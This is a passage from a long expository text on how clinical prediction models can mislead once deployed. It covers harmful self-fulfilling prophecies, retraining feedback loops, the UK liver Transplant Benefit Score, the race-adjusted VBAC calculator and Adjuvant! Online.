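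Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when using a model can harm patients without lowering its AUC. They considered a model that uses one yes-or-no characteristic to decide who gets treated, replacing a policy of treating everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups but the model reserves it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC can't fall. If everyone was treated before, the patients who lose the treatment are harmed. In simulations, this occurred without unusually large treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

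Conversely, a hospital that retires models when their AUC falls can lose a useful one. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 20% of one group and 10% of another will have a heart attack. A model identifies the high-risk group, doctors treat them, and their risk falls to 10%. This prevents 100 heart attacks per 1,000 high-risk patients, but the model's AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50, the score for guessing, because both groups now have the same risk.

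In simple cases where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, someone who knows which policy applied can tell from the change in AUC whether the model helped or harmed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this to judge models that are already in use but were never properly tested, and don't recommend it as a test for new ones. The method also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one.

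A calibration check would show that something had changed in both examples. The cancer model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. The heart model predicts a 20% risk of heart attack for high-risk patients, but only 10% have one. Both models are now badly calibrated, although using the cancer model is causing deaths while using the heart model is preventing heart attacks.

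Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. For each type of patient, either treatment stayed the same or changing it had no effect on the outcome. The cancer model's 40% could still be correct after the hospital withdrew radiotherapy only if radiotherapy didn't affect survival.

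They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. If radiotherapy did nothing for survival, a model that led doctors to stop it would still spare patients the side effects and save money. The proof also covers only models that give each patient one prediction regardless of treatment. An engine that correctly predicted each drug's result could stay calibrated while doctors switched patients to better drugs.

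### Retraining on outcomes the model influenced

Developers often respond to poor calibration by updating the model with recent records. In the cancer example, the updated model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. It would now be well calibrated, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar cycle for ECMO, the machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. They imagine a hospital that doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital doesn't offer these patients ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model, the prediction falls to 0%. If ECMO improved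 in the meantime, nobody would find out whether it could now save such patients.

Retraining a model can also undo the benefit of an effective treatment. Suppose 40% of a group of sepsis patients would develop dangerously low blood pressure, and early treatment lowers that to 20%. Doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, so they treat this group. A model retrained on the results predicts a 20% risk, and doctors stop treating. The rate rises back to 40%, and after the next retraining the predicted risk is again high enough for treatment.

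A treatment-ranking engine could adjust for which treatment each patient received, but its own recommendations may remove the variation it needs to compare treatments. If doctors always follow its advice, every patient of a given type gets the top-ranked drug. A mistaken ranking then becomes permanent because the new records have no overlap, meaning no similar patients who received different drugs.

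Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, points out that the outcomes don't reveal such mistakes. In one example, doctors predict a poor outcome for an unconscious patient in intensive care, withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. If doctors do this with 100 patients, all 100 predictions come true. The records look the same whether none or half of those patients would have recovered with continued treatment.

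### What monitoring can detect

Hospitals should therefore monitor treatments and outcomes as well as the accuracy of predictions. In the cancer example, a simple chart for patients with fast-growing tumours would show radiotherapy use falling from 100% to zero and survival from 40% to 20%. Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow the advice, since a model can seem to become less accurate because it prompted effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance.

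Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things may change at the same time. A new drug could arrive in the same month as the cancer model and raise survival by 20 points among patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival would then stay at 40%, and the chart would not show the model's harm. A hospital could compare itself with one that doesn't use the model, but the two may differ in other ways.

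### Randomising access to the tool

A *cluster randomised trial* gives the tool to some doctors, wards or hospitals, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with everyone else's. New drugs and changes in the mix of patients affect both groups alike, so they don't distort the comparison. The result also reflects whether doctors follow, ignore or misread the advice, which tests on old records can't measure.

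Such a trial doesn't show whether the engine's percentages are correct. As van Amsterdam and colleagues explained in 2024, doctors in both groups still choose each patient's treatment, so comparisons between treatments within the trial remain confounded. Checking the percentages requires a trial that randomly assigns the treatments themselves. An engine might also improve care just by reminding doctors to act on high blood pressure, even if its ranking of the drugs were worthless. Adding a third group of doctors who get only the reminder would separate the effect of the reminder from that of the ranking.

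Cluster trials can be slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear. For common conditions, though, the number of patients needed is manageable. Detecting a rise in blood pressure control from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500 patients per group if patients were randomised individually. Randomising doctors takes more, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per doctor and a typical correlation of 0.02 between their results, the trial needs about three times as many patients, or roughly 44 doctors per group. A company already introducing its software one clinic at a time could randomise the order and compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting.

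## A deployed system examined: the UK liver transplant score

Since 20 March 2018, a statistical score called the Transplant Benefit Score has helped decide which patient on the UK waiting list gets the first offer of a donated liver. Like a treatment ranking engine, it compares potential outcomes, in this case how long each patient would live with a particular liver and how long without a transplant, but it uses them to rank patients rather than treatments. The score went into national use without a randomised trial, so researchers have also had to judge its effects from routine records.

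### How the score ranks patients

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, used to offer each liver to a transplant centre by region, and the centre chose a patient according to need. A national system replaced this. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new system aims to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. These aims can conflict, because the patient closest to death is not always the one who would gain the most years.

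The score covers livers from donors who died when their brains stopped functioning. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped still go to transplant centres, which pick the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) shows that brain-death donors fell from 56% of all deceased organ donors in 2021/22 to 45% in 2025/26, so the score applies to a shrinking share of donors.

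Patients in immediate danger come first. For the remaining livers, a random draw sends about 10% to people with "variant syndromes", for whom the usual measures of liver failure aren't relevant. The rest go to people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. For each adult with a compatible blood group and weight, the computer calculates

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

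Someone expected to live 1,600 of the next 1,826 days with the liver and 500 without it scores 1,100. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, though the surgeons can decline it. Centres must send regular updates to keep blood results recent (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission*, 2025). If a patient has deteriorated since the last update, the score will probably be too low.

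### Estimating survival without a transplant

The first quantity in the formula is easier to estimate because hospitals follow people after a transplant. The statisticians used data from 3,484 adult transplants from 2006 to 2012, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). They counted survival as ending when the patient died or the new liver failed, whichever came first. This understates how long patients live, because some people whose new liver fails get another one.

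The estimate of survival without a transplant came from 4,827 adults who joined the waiting list in the same years, and measured the time until a patient died or became too ill to stay on the list. But most patients leave the list because they get a liver, and nobody sees how long they would have lived without it. Surgeons generally gave livers to the patients who needed them most, so the patients whose records stop early are often those who would have died soon without a transplant.

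Suppose 100 people are waiting for a liver, 50 of them very ill and 50 stable. Surgeons soon transplant 40 of the very ill. Over the next year, five of the ten very ill patients still waiting die, as do five of the 50 stable patients. The death rate among the 60 people without transplants is therefore 17%. If nobody had received a transplant, and the 40 had died at the same rate as the other ten very ill patients, 30 of the 100 would have died, a rate of 30%.

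The statisticians corrected for this with the same kind of censoring weights that analysts use for incomplete costs. In the example, each very ill patient who remains counts as five people, which gives (25 + 5) / 100, or 30%. The statisticians calculated the weights by estimating each patient's chance of getting a transplant from the variables already in the survival model, such as age, disease and blood results. If surgeons also considered something not covered by those variables, such as frailty, the model would overestimate how long the 40 would have lived without a transplant, and patients like them would score too low.

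Weighting also can't supply data that nobody has. Few patients are still waiting after two years, but the score needs a survival curve that covers five years. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of one type of patient would be alive after two years without a transplant. Averaged over all patients of that type, survival between years two and five would be 184 days if half of those remaining died each year, and 438 days if none died. The score could therefore differ by 254 points depending on a part of the curve with hardly any observations.

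When they updated the models, the statisticians looked at other registries, drew up a baseline curve they considered clinically realistic, and labelled it "simulated". That was probably better than extrapolating from a handful of unusual patients who had waited for years, but three of the five years in the calculation therefore rest largely on expert judgement.

### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

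Liver cancer usually develops in people who already have chronic liver disease. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added cancer to test how the score handled the combination. Predicted survival without a transplant typically doubled with one small tumour or several tumours, and rose by about half with a large one. Because longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score, adding cancer made patients less likely to be offered a liver.

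In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). This figure shows that the scheme served them badly, but it doesn't measure the error in the predictions, because it also depends on how long patients wait. If 1% of patients die each month in two groups, and one group waits three months for a liver while the other waits nine, the share who die will be about three times as high in the second group.

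Judging by the statisticians' own tables, the odd result may have come partly from how they handled the year in which a patient joined the list. They had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, and both models included that year. Future patients had no year in the data, so the statisticians assigned them the earliest one, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. In the non-cancer data, the death rate was highest in 2006. In the cancer data, the rate in 2009 was well below the rates in 2010 and 2011.

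The next table shows how much this choice could matter. The two percentages in the top row are invented, and the others follow from the published hazard ratios.

| Year assigned to new patients | Alive after two years without a transplant: no cancer | Alive after two years without a transplant: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 and 2009, as used | 40% | 70% |
| 2011 for both | 65% | 40% |
| 2012 for both | 54% | 78% |

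Setting the year to 2011 for both groups changes the estimated effect of cancer from improving survival to worsening it, and setting it to 2012 changes it back. These swings are probably mostly chance, since the cancer model had only 660 patients, about 165 a year. The group that later updated the models noticed that the curves moved a great deal with the choice of year, so it combined the years into longer periods.

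The two groups also overlapped little in their levels of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood as the liver fails. Bilirubin was at or below 34.5 in three-quarters of the cancer patients and at or above 32 in three-quarters of the others. A prediction for someone with both a tumour and a badly failing liver was therefore based on very few similar patients.

In *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023), Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, transplant specialists from Leeds and London, defended the score. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. Both points would justify lower scores for many cancer patients. But the cancer's return affects survival after a transplant, so it can't explain why adding a tumour would lengthen survival without a transplant.

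The point about stable livers is more persuasive. Doctors list some people because of a tumour while their liver still works fairly well, so these patients may be healthier than others with the same blood results. The score only has to predict accurately for each type of patient; cancer itself need not prolong life. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the pattern could be real among the patients in the records and still lead to dangerous advice. Someone who joined the list with a failing liver and then developed a tumour would move down the ranking, even though the tumour had made their outlook worse.

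### The five-year limit and younger patients

The score does not count survival beyond five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with.

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 2 years | 4 years |
| First 10 | 7 years | 9 years |
| First 15 | 12 years | 11 years |
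| Whole life | 27 years | 11 years |

With the five-year limit, the older patient scores 1,461 and the younger one about 730, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life. The older patient leads because the younger one is expected to survive longer without a transplant, and the limit excludes the later years that would outweigh this. With the same limit, the two would tie at 1,461 if both were expected to die after one year without a transplant.

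A 2024 modelling study based on patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh found a gap of about this size, with a median score of 1,317 for patients aged 60 and over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival after a transplant is capped at 1,826 days (five years), so a patient who scores 1,317 must be predicted to survive 509 days or less without one. The cap affects most patients, since NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 83% of adults who have a planned liver transplant survive at least five years.

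Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that if you are under 45, "no matter how ill, it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes this remark and describes a patient, Meredith, who discovered the effect of age by entering figures into an app. The medians show a large disadvantage for younger patients, but they don't establish that a high score is impossible, because half of these patients scored above 706.

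The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients also widened after the scheme began. Before it, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, which cites the BBC. The article gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another, presumably for different age groups.

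The defence of the scheme is that the old system also disadvantaged some patients. According to the Edinburgh study, the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, death rates then evened out across the ages, and deaths soon after joining the list declined. Prasad called transplantation a "zero-sum game", in which changing the rules to help one patient harms another. That is true while livers are scarce, but keeping the existing rules also helps some patients at the expense of others, so the argument can't show which rules are best.

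A longer limit would make survival harder to estimate. Fifteen-year survival is known only for people who had a transplant at least 15 years ago, and surgery and drugs have changed since then. Counting whole lifetimes would also give young patients a large advantage over old ones, and some people would consider that unfair too.

### What the fall in deaths can show

Allen, Taylor and colleagues presented the evidence for the scheme in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). Using patients whose records had not gone into the models, they simulated who would have received each liver if patients had been ranked by survival without a transplant, survival after one, or the difference between the two. They reported that deaths on the waiting list fell with benefit-based offering.

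But when a simulation gives a liver to someone else, the patient who actually received it goes back on the list, and a model has to predict what happens next because no record shows it. In simulations for the later update, for example, the total years of life included expected survival on the list. If the same model both ranks patients and predicts these missing outcomes, its mistakes will be hard to see. A model that overestimates how long cancer patients survive without a transplant would rank them too low and then predict that few of them die.

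Comparing actual outcomes before and after March 2018 avoids that problem. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) gives the share of adults who died on the waiting list or had to leave it because their condition worsened. The ranges cover separate yearly groups of patients.

| Died or became too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
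|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining the list | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

About 950 adults join the list each year, so chance could move a yearly figure by about two percentage points either way. The best year, at 6%, was better than chance can easily explain, while any increase in the worst year was small enough to be due to chance. The scheme as a whole therefore doesn't seem to have caused a large rise in deaths.

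The good years are much harder to credit to the score. National offering began on the same day, and sharing livers across the whole country might have saved lives with any sensible ranking. The supply of livers also matters, because fewer people die waiting in a year with more transplants. Between 59% and 74% of patients had a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on when they joined.

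For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients appeared in the ranking. Named offers stopped from 27 March to 9 July 2020 because of the pandemic, and four centres temporarily closed for adult transplants the following winter.

The score never covered livers from donors whose hearts stopped, but the ages and diseases of the patients who received these livers changed as well. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a charity's response to a later review of the scheme, suggests this is partly because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often affects younger adults. If so, the score affected who received both kinds of liver, and comparing the two doesn't show what would have happened without it.

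Overall totals can also hide harm to particular groups. If deaths on the waiting list fall by 30 among older patients and rise by 10 among cancer patients, there are 20 fewer deaths overall. The cancer patients still have reason to complain, even if the change is a success judged by the total alone.

### The 2022 update and its inpatient error

Long before the *Lancet* letter, the scheme's monitoring committee had noticed that cancer patients were receiving few offers. In November 2019, the national Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group to update the models. Its members included Ian Rowe, who later co-wrote the letter, and Varuna Aluvihare, who later co-wrote the reply defending the score.

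They extended the data to 2016, which raised the number of cancer patients with complete records from 660 to 1,387. They then ran 14 simulations on people who had been on the list in 2018/19, using different data, baseline years and variables. They compared the results by deaths and removals, total years of life, and how often a cancer patient came top. The last was a reasonable response to the complaints, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a model could put the "right" number of cancer patients at the top and still choose the wrong ones.

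The working group also decided to keep only variables that were statistically significant. One of these was whether a patient without cancer was in hospital when they joined the list. In the original model, being in hospital made almost no difference to the risk of dying or becoming too ill, with a hazard ratio of 0.98. In the updated model the ratio was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.96), so patients ill enough to be in hospital appeared to have about half the risk of similar patients at home.

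If 40% of a certain type of outpatient would be alive after two years without a transplant, that ratio raises the prediction for an inpatient of the same type to 61%, so the inpatient would lose priority. One possible explanation is that inpatients got livers so quickly that few stayed on the list long enough to show how they would have fared without one, and that the weights didn't fully correct for this. Centres also didn't record hospital stays until September 2007, so the statisticians used a model to fill in the earlier values.

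NHS Blood and Transplant listed the figure of 0.54 in its methods paper in November 2021. The update still took effect on 4 October 2022, and the variable stayed in use until 23 May 2023, when the organisation set the variable's effect to zero after discussions with the monitoring committee. A significance test assesses only whether chance could easily explain a pattern, but a doctor reading the hazard ratios could have asked why being in hospital appeared to be beneficial.

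Such checks are easier when outsiders can read the model, and in April 2025 a group of patient charities asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed and shared openly (PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025)). The methods paper publishes its coefficients, but they could mislead even an expert. In the table for the final non-cancer model, the figures for bilirubin and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) appear to be swapped relative to the previous table. That may be only a typing error, but anyone who rebuilt the score from this table would get the wrong answers.

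### Which faults better statistics could fix

Better data and modelling would correct some of the score's faults and leave others untouched.

| Fault | Kind | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatients appear to be at lower risk | Estimation error | Doctors checking each coefficient before launch |
| Adding cancer lengthens predicted survival | Mostly estimation error | More patients, a stable baseline and tests on patients who have both conditions |
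| Almost no data after two years | Estimation problem | Outside data, and a margin of error on the score |
| Counting stops at five years | Choice of target | A longer limit, with less certain predictions |
| Quality of life is left out | Choice of target | A reliable way to measure it |
| Urgency and years gained pull in different directions | Value judgement | A public decision about what livers are for |

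In the example of the 30-year-old and the 65-year-old, we assumed that the predicted survival times were exactly right. The five-year score still ranked the patient with less to gain first, so better predictions would not have changed the ranking.

The line between a choice of target and a value judgement isn't always clear. Designers may choose a five-year horizon because the data go no further, but that choice also determines how much a young person's later life counts. If they present it as a technical matter, patients have no obvious opportunity to object. Conversely, an estimation error can look like a policy. A cancer patient who is never offered a liver can't tell whether the designers decided to put others first or picked an unlucky baseline year.

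### The 2025 review

The British Liver Trust, another charity, told patients that the formal review in 2025 was meant to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. The review's draft recommendations, which PSC Support discussed in September 2025, dealt with all three kinds of fault.

The review recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable", which leaves open how to adjust for it. Removing age from the formulas would make the predictions less accurate, and they would still leave out the years a young patient stands to gain beyond the five-year limit. Correcting the ranking for age afterwards would preserve the accuracy of the predictions, but someone would have to decide how large the correction should be.

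The review recommended that a needs-based score include quality of life and other clinical factors, as well as the standard score for the severity of liver disease. It accepted that the risk of death doesn't fully capture need. People with primary sclerosing cholangitis may live for years with severe symptoms, and a score based on survival gives little weight to those symptoms. The review also acknowledged a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients.

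Scoring patients by need instead of benefit would remove one prediction from the formula, survival after the transplant. The score would still depend on the risk of dying without a transplant, which the statisticians found hardest to estimate. A needs-based score could also give more livers to people too ill to benefit for long, which is one reason to consider benefit.

The review recommended introducing an appeals process immediately. An appeal lets a doctor raise facts that the variables miss, such as a rare complication. The review also proposed a score calculator to help patients and doctors understand a ranking. It suggested bringing cancer and the variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. These points would quickly correct a known disadvantage, but they would be a policy decision added to the prediction and would need revising whenever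 the underlying model changed.

PSC Support welcomed most of this, but objected that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. It wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until a new system had been shown to be fair.

In November 2025, statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Rowe would lead its implementation with Lisa Mumford, NHS Blood and Transplant's head of organ donation and transplantation studies. One of the score's published critics is now responsible for redesigning it. The bulletin gave no date for a new score.

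## Estimates applied to the wrong patients or the wrong decision

The liver score estimates survival under both options, with the organ and without it. Many other clinical calculators estimate the outcome of only one option, or are based on the records of people quite unlike the patient being treated, but clinicians have used them anyway. The best-documented American example concerns childbirth.

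### One side of a choice between two births

A woman who has had a caesarean can schedule another or attempt labour. Labour may end in a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) or in an unplanned caesarean, which causes more complications than a planned one. In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of US research hospitals, published a formula that estimates a woman's chance of VBAC if she attempts labour, based on her age, body mass index, race and ethnicity, any earlier vaginal births and the reason for her previous caesarean.

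The data came from term births at the network's hospitals between 1999 and 2002, according to the current version's web page, the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. Every woman had attempted labour. The formula therefore gives the success rate among women who tried, not how similar women fared after a planned caesarean. No randomised trial has compared the two choices, according to the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' guideline (ACOG 2017).

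To choose between attempting labour and a planned caesarean, clinicians need figures for the harms as well as the chance of success. Suppose serious complications follow 2% of successful attempts at labour, 10% of failed ones and 4% of planned caesareans. With a chance of success p, attempting labour carries a risk of 2p + 10(1 − p) per cent, which is below 4% only if p is above 75%. But each caesarean also makes later pregnancies riskier. If a woman wants more children and counts that risk as two extra percentage points of harm for every caesarean, planned or not, the break-even point falls to 60%. At a 65% chance of success, counting later pregnancies therefore changes the lower-risk choice from a planned caesarean to attempting labour.

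The calculator's developers did compare complications in a separate 2009 analysis. According to *Validation of a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery* (Maykin, Mularz and colleagues, 2017), the results favour a planned caesarean when the predicted chance of a vaginal birth is below 70%. The comparison was observational, though, and a single threshold doesn't account for how many children a woman wants.

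It is also easy to compare the wrong groups. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that among Black and Latina women, severe complications were more common after planned caesareans than after VBACs. A VBAC is an attempt at labour that succeeded, so this compares only the successful attempts with all planned caesareans. In the invented example, the same comparison gives a risk of 2% for VBAC and 4% for planned caesarean, which makes labour look half as risky. But a woman with a 60% chance of success who attempts labour has a 5.2% risk, which is higher than the 4% for a planned caesarean.

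### Low scores and the race adjustment

*Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original formula gave Black and Hispanic women scores 5 to 15 percentage points lower, on average, than White women with identical clinical details. Consumer Reports' *Taking Race Out of an Equation for Childbirth* reconstructed the score of Torri Mockler, whose mother is Black and Native American and whose father is White. The formula gave her a 49.5% chance when she was marked as African American and a 65.7% chance when she was not.

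The developers had found that marriage and private insurance were also associated with success, but they left those out and kept race. Black women in the data did succeed less often. However, the success rate depends partly on doctors, who decide when to stop waiting and operate. If doctors operated sooner on Black women in labour around 2000, the formula would treat the effect of those decisions as part of a Black woman's own chance of success two decades later.

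Maykin and colleagues tested the original version on 568 women who attempted labour at a Los Angeles hospital.

| Predicted chance of VBAC | Women | Average prediction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | 30 | 29% | 57% |
| 35% to 65% | 229 | 52% | 61% |
| Above 65% | 309 | 79% | 79% |

Of the 30 women with the lowest scores, 28 were Black or Hispanic. Neither ethnicity nor body mass index was associated with success at this hospital.

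With only 30 women, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 39% to 75%. They may also have been unusually determined, since they had gone ahead despite poor odds. Most earlier tests found the opposite error, with women given low predictions succeeding less often than predicted. But in most of those studies, women with predictions below 40% made up no more than 8% of attempts, so there is little data in the range where a low cut-off would apply.

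A woman's chance of success depends on where she gives birth, which the calculator leaves out. Most staff at the Los Angeles hospital encouraged attempts, and obstetricians in general had become more patient with slow labours since the formula's data were collected. Maykin and colleagues also cite work by Fagerberg and colleagues, who made the predictions more accurate by adding each delivery ward's caesarean rate.

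### From a probability to a rule

The developers discourage using cut-offs to forbid labour, but many practices seem to have done something close to that. Thornton, Liese and colleagues (2020), in *Calculators Estimating the Likelihood of Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, surveyed 1,305 US midwives. Forty percent had to use the scores when counselling patients, and more than one in five said the scores were used to discourage or prohibit labour. More than twice as many practices used the scores to discourage labour as to encourage it.

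Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020. At one site, an obstetrician described a policy of performing a caesarean on anyone who scored below 63%. One patient, given the pseudonym Beatriz, had a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her score was 40% if her doctor ticked Hispanic and 56% if the doctor ticked White. The doctor urged her to choose White because Hispanic would "knock you down a few points".

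A Black patient with a score of 12% had a VBAC after her obstetrician supported her. Her score may still have been correct, because about one in eight women with a correct score of 12% will succeed. But a strict cut-off could have denied her the chance to try. Most of the study's data came from two Californian hospitals that didn't use cut-offs, so we can't tell from it how common such policies were.

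Low scores also had milder uses. UNC's *TOLAC Counseling Algorithm* (2016), a protocol from a North Carolina hospital, listed a predicted chance of successful vaginal birth below 40% among the reasons to send a patient for a specialist consultation. *Examining the Impact of the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Risk Calculator Estimation* (2019) argues for identifying women whose attempt at vaginal birth is likely to fail, because a failed attempt does more harm than a planned cesarean.

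### The 2021 revision

In 2021 the developers removed race and ethnicity from the formula and added a question about high blood pressure. In their own data, the new version had an AUC of 0.75, the same as the old one. William Grobman, who led the work on both versions, told Consumer Reports that a calculator would be "a fundamental bad" if it made race look like biology.

*Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth* (Nittur, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) compared the old and new versions on 225 women in California. For the 83 who were Black or Hispanic, the average prediction rose from 60% with the old version to 69% with the new one, and 76% of them had a VBAC. With so few women, the observed rate could differ from the true one by up to about nine points by chance, so the result is compatible with the new average but not with the old one.

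Another widely quoted result comes from Boston Medical Center, where 44% of the Black women who had a VBAC would have scored below 60% on the old version of the calculator, against 12% on the version without race. These figures measure the share of successful attempts that a strict 60% rule would have prevented. They are weak evidence that the old version was inaccurate, because even an accurate calculator gives low scores to some women who go on to succeed. If 100 women each have a 50% chance and are told so, about 50 will succeed, all of them with an "unfavourable" score.

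Removing race makes the formula less accurate at some hospitals. Adjei, McMillan and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, followed 910 attempts at one urban hospital and found that the old version, which included race, underestimated success among Black and Hispanic women. Even so, only 61% of Black women there succeeded, compared with 73% of all patients. If other variables don't explain that gap, a formula without race will be too optimistic for Black women at that hospital. A manager planning operating theatre shifts would want the lower figure, but giving it to a woman choosing how to give birth may discourage her from trying because of a fault in the hospital's care.

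Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found no national change in the rates of attempted labour or VBAC after the revision, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. The ratios of later to earlier rates were between 0.99 and 1.04. Perhaps the scores had discouraged fewer women from attempting labour than critics feared, or clinicians who wanted to discourage it found other reasons. A national average could also obscure a change at the minority of hospitals with strict cut-offs. Of the women who attempted labour, 67% of Black women and 77% of White women gave birth vaginally.

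The current version still covers only women who attempted labour between 1999 and 2002. The MFMU Network warns that its estimate should not be the only basis for a decision about care.

### Adjuvant! Online and women outside its data

Adjuvant! Online addressed the decision its users faced, which was whether a woman should add hormone therapy or chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer to lower the risk that the cancer returns. The program used her age and details of her tumour to estimate her ten-year risks and how much each treatment would reduce them. *Internet tools to enhance breast cancer care* calls it probably the most widely used tool for this purpose.

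Adjuvant! Online, a tool for estimating the benefit of drug treatment after breast cancer surgery, combined baseline risks from patient records with treatment effects from pooled trials, as the statistician Frank Harrell recommends. But the baseline risks came from US cancer registry data on women aged 36 to 69, and doctors in other countries used the tool for patients outside that age range.

*An investigation into the performance of the Adjuvant! Online prognostic programme* (Campbell, Taylor and colleagues, 2009) compared the programme's predictions with the outcomes of 1,065 women diagnosed with breast cancer in Oxford between 1986 and 1996. The programme overestimated ten-year overall survival by 5.5 percentage points and breast cancer-specific survival by 4.5 points, according to *Communicating prognosis to women with early breast cancer*, a 2019 overview of such tools.

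An error in estimated survival without chemotherapy also causes an error in the estimated benefit. Suppose chemotherapy cuts the rate of death from breast cancer by a fifth, and the program estimates that 80% of women like the patient would survive breast cancer for ten years without it. Chemotherapy would then raise survival to 0.80^0.8, or 83.65%, a gain of 3.65 points. If the true figure without chemotherapy is 75.5%, as an error of the Oxford size would imply, the gain is about 4.4 points, so the program slightly understates the benefit.

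In older women the program can instead overstate the benefit of chemotherapy, because they more often die of other causes. If it assumed an 80% chance of surviving all other causes for ten years when the true chance was 65%, it would overstate untreated survival by 12 points (64% instead of 52%). The 3.65-point gain in breast cancer survival would appear as a gain of 2.9 points in overall survival, when the real gain would be 2.4. A doctor who knows only that the program overestimated survival therefore can't tell whether it overstated the benefit of chemotherapy, because that depends on whether it underestimated deaths from breast cancer or from other causes.

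*Comparison of the Ability of Different Clinical Treatment Scores to Estimate Prognosis* reports that Dutch researchers found the program overestimated survival in women under 40 and women over 69. The registry data included only women aged 36 to 69. The same paper cites another large Dutch series in which the program underestimated survival, so no single correction would have worked even within the Netherlands.

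Adjuvant! Online had done well in a Canadian test, and in *Accuracy validation of adjuvant! online in Taiwanese breast cancer patients* its predictions matched the outcomes of women with low-risk early cancers. The Taiwanese researchers recommended it only to users who knew its limitations, as the program's own instructions also advised. That advice is hard to follow because the size of the error varied substantially between subgroups, as the 2019 overview found across 13 studies.

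PREDICT, a British tool for the same decision, is unrelated to the New Zealand heart model of the same name. The 2019 overview found ten outside tests of it, all in Western populations, so they don't show how accurate its predictions are for Asian women, although researchers had tested Adjuvant! in that group. PREDICT was accurate for ten-year survival except in several subgroups, but it significantly overestimated survival at five years. A doctor could therefore trust its ten-year figure more than its five-year one. These results apply only to the versions available at the time, since refitting a model changes its predictions and can introduce new errors, as the 2022 update of the liver score did.

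### Watson for Oncology and the opinions of one hospital

IBM's Watson for Oncology also gave doctors a list of cancer treatments, sorted into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". IBM engineers and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the software on a small number of invented ("synthetic") patients, and the recommendations for each type of cancer reflected the expertise of a few specialists. They weren't based on how past patients had fared, though the list looked much like the output of a treatment ranking engine.

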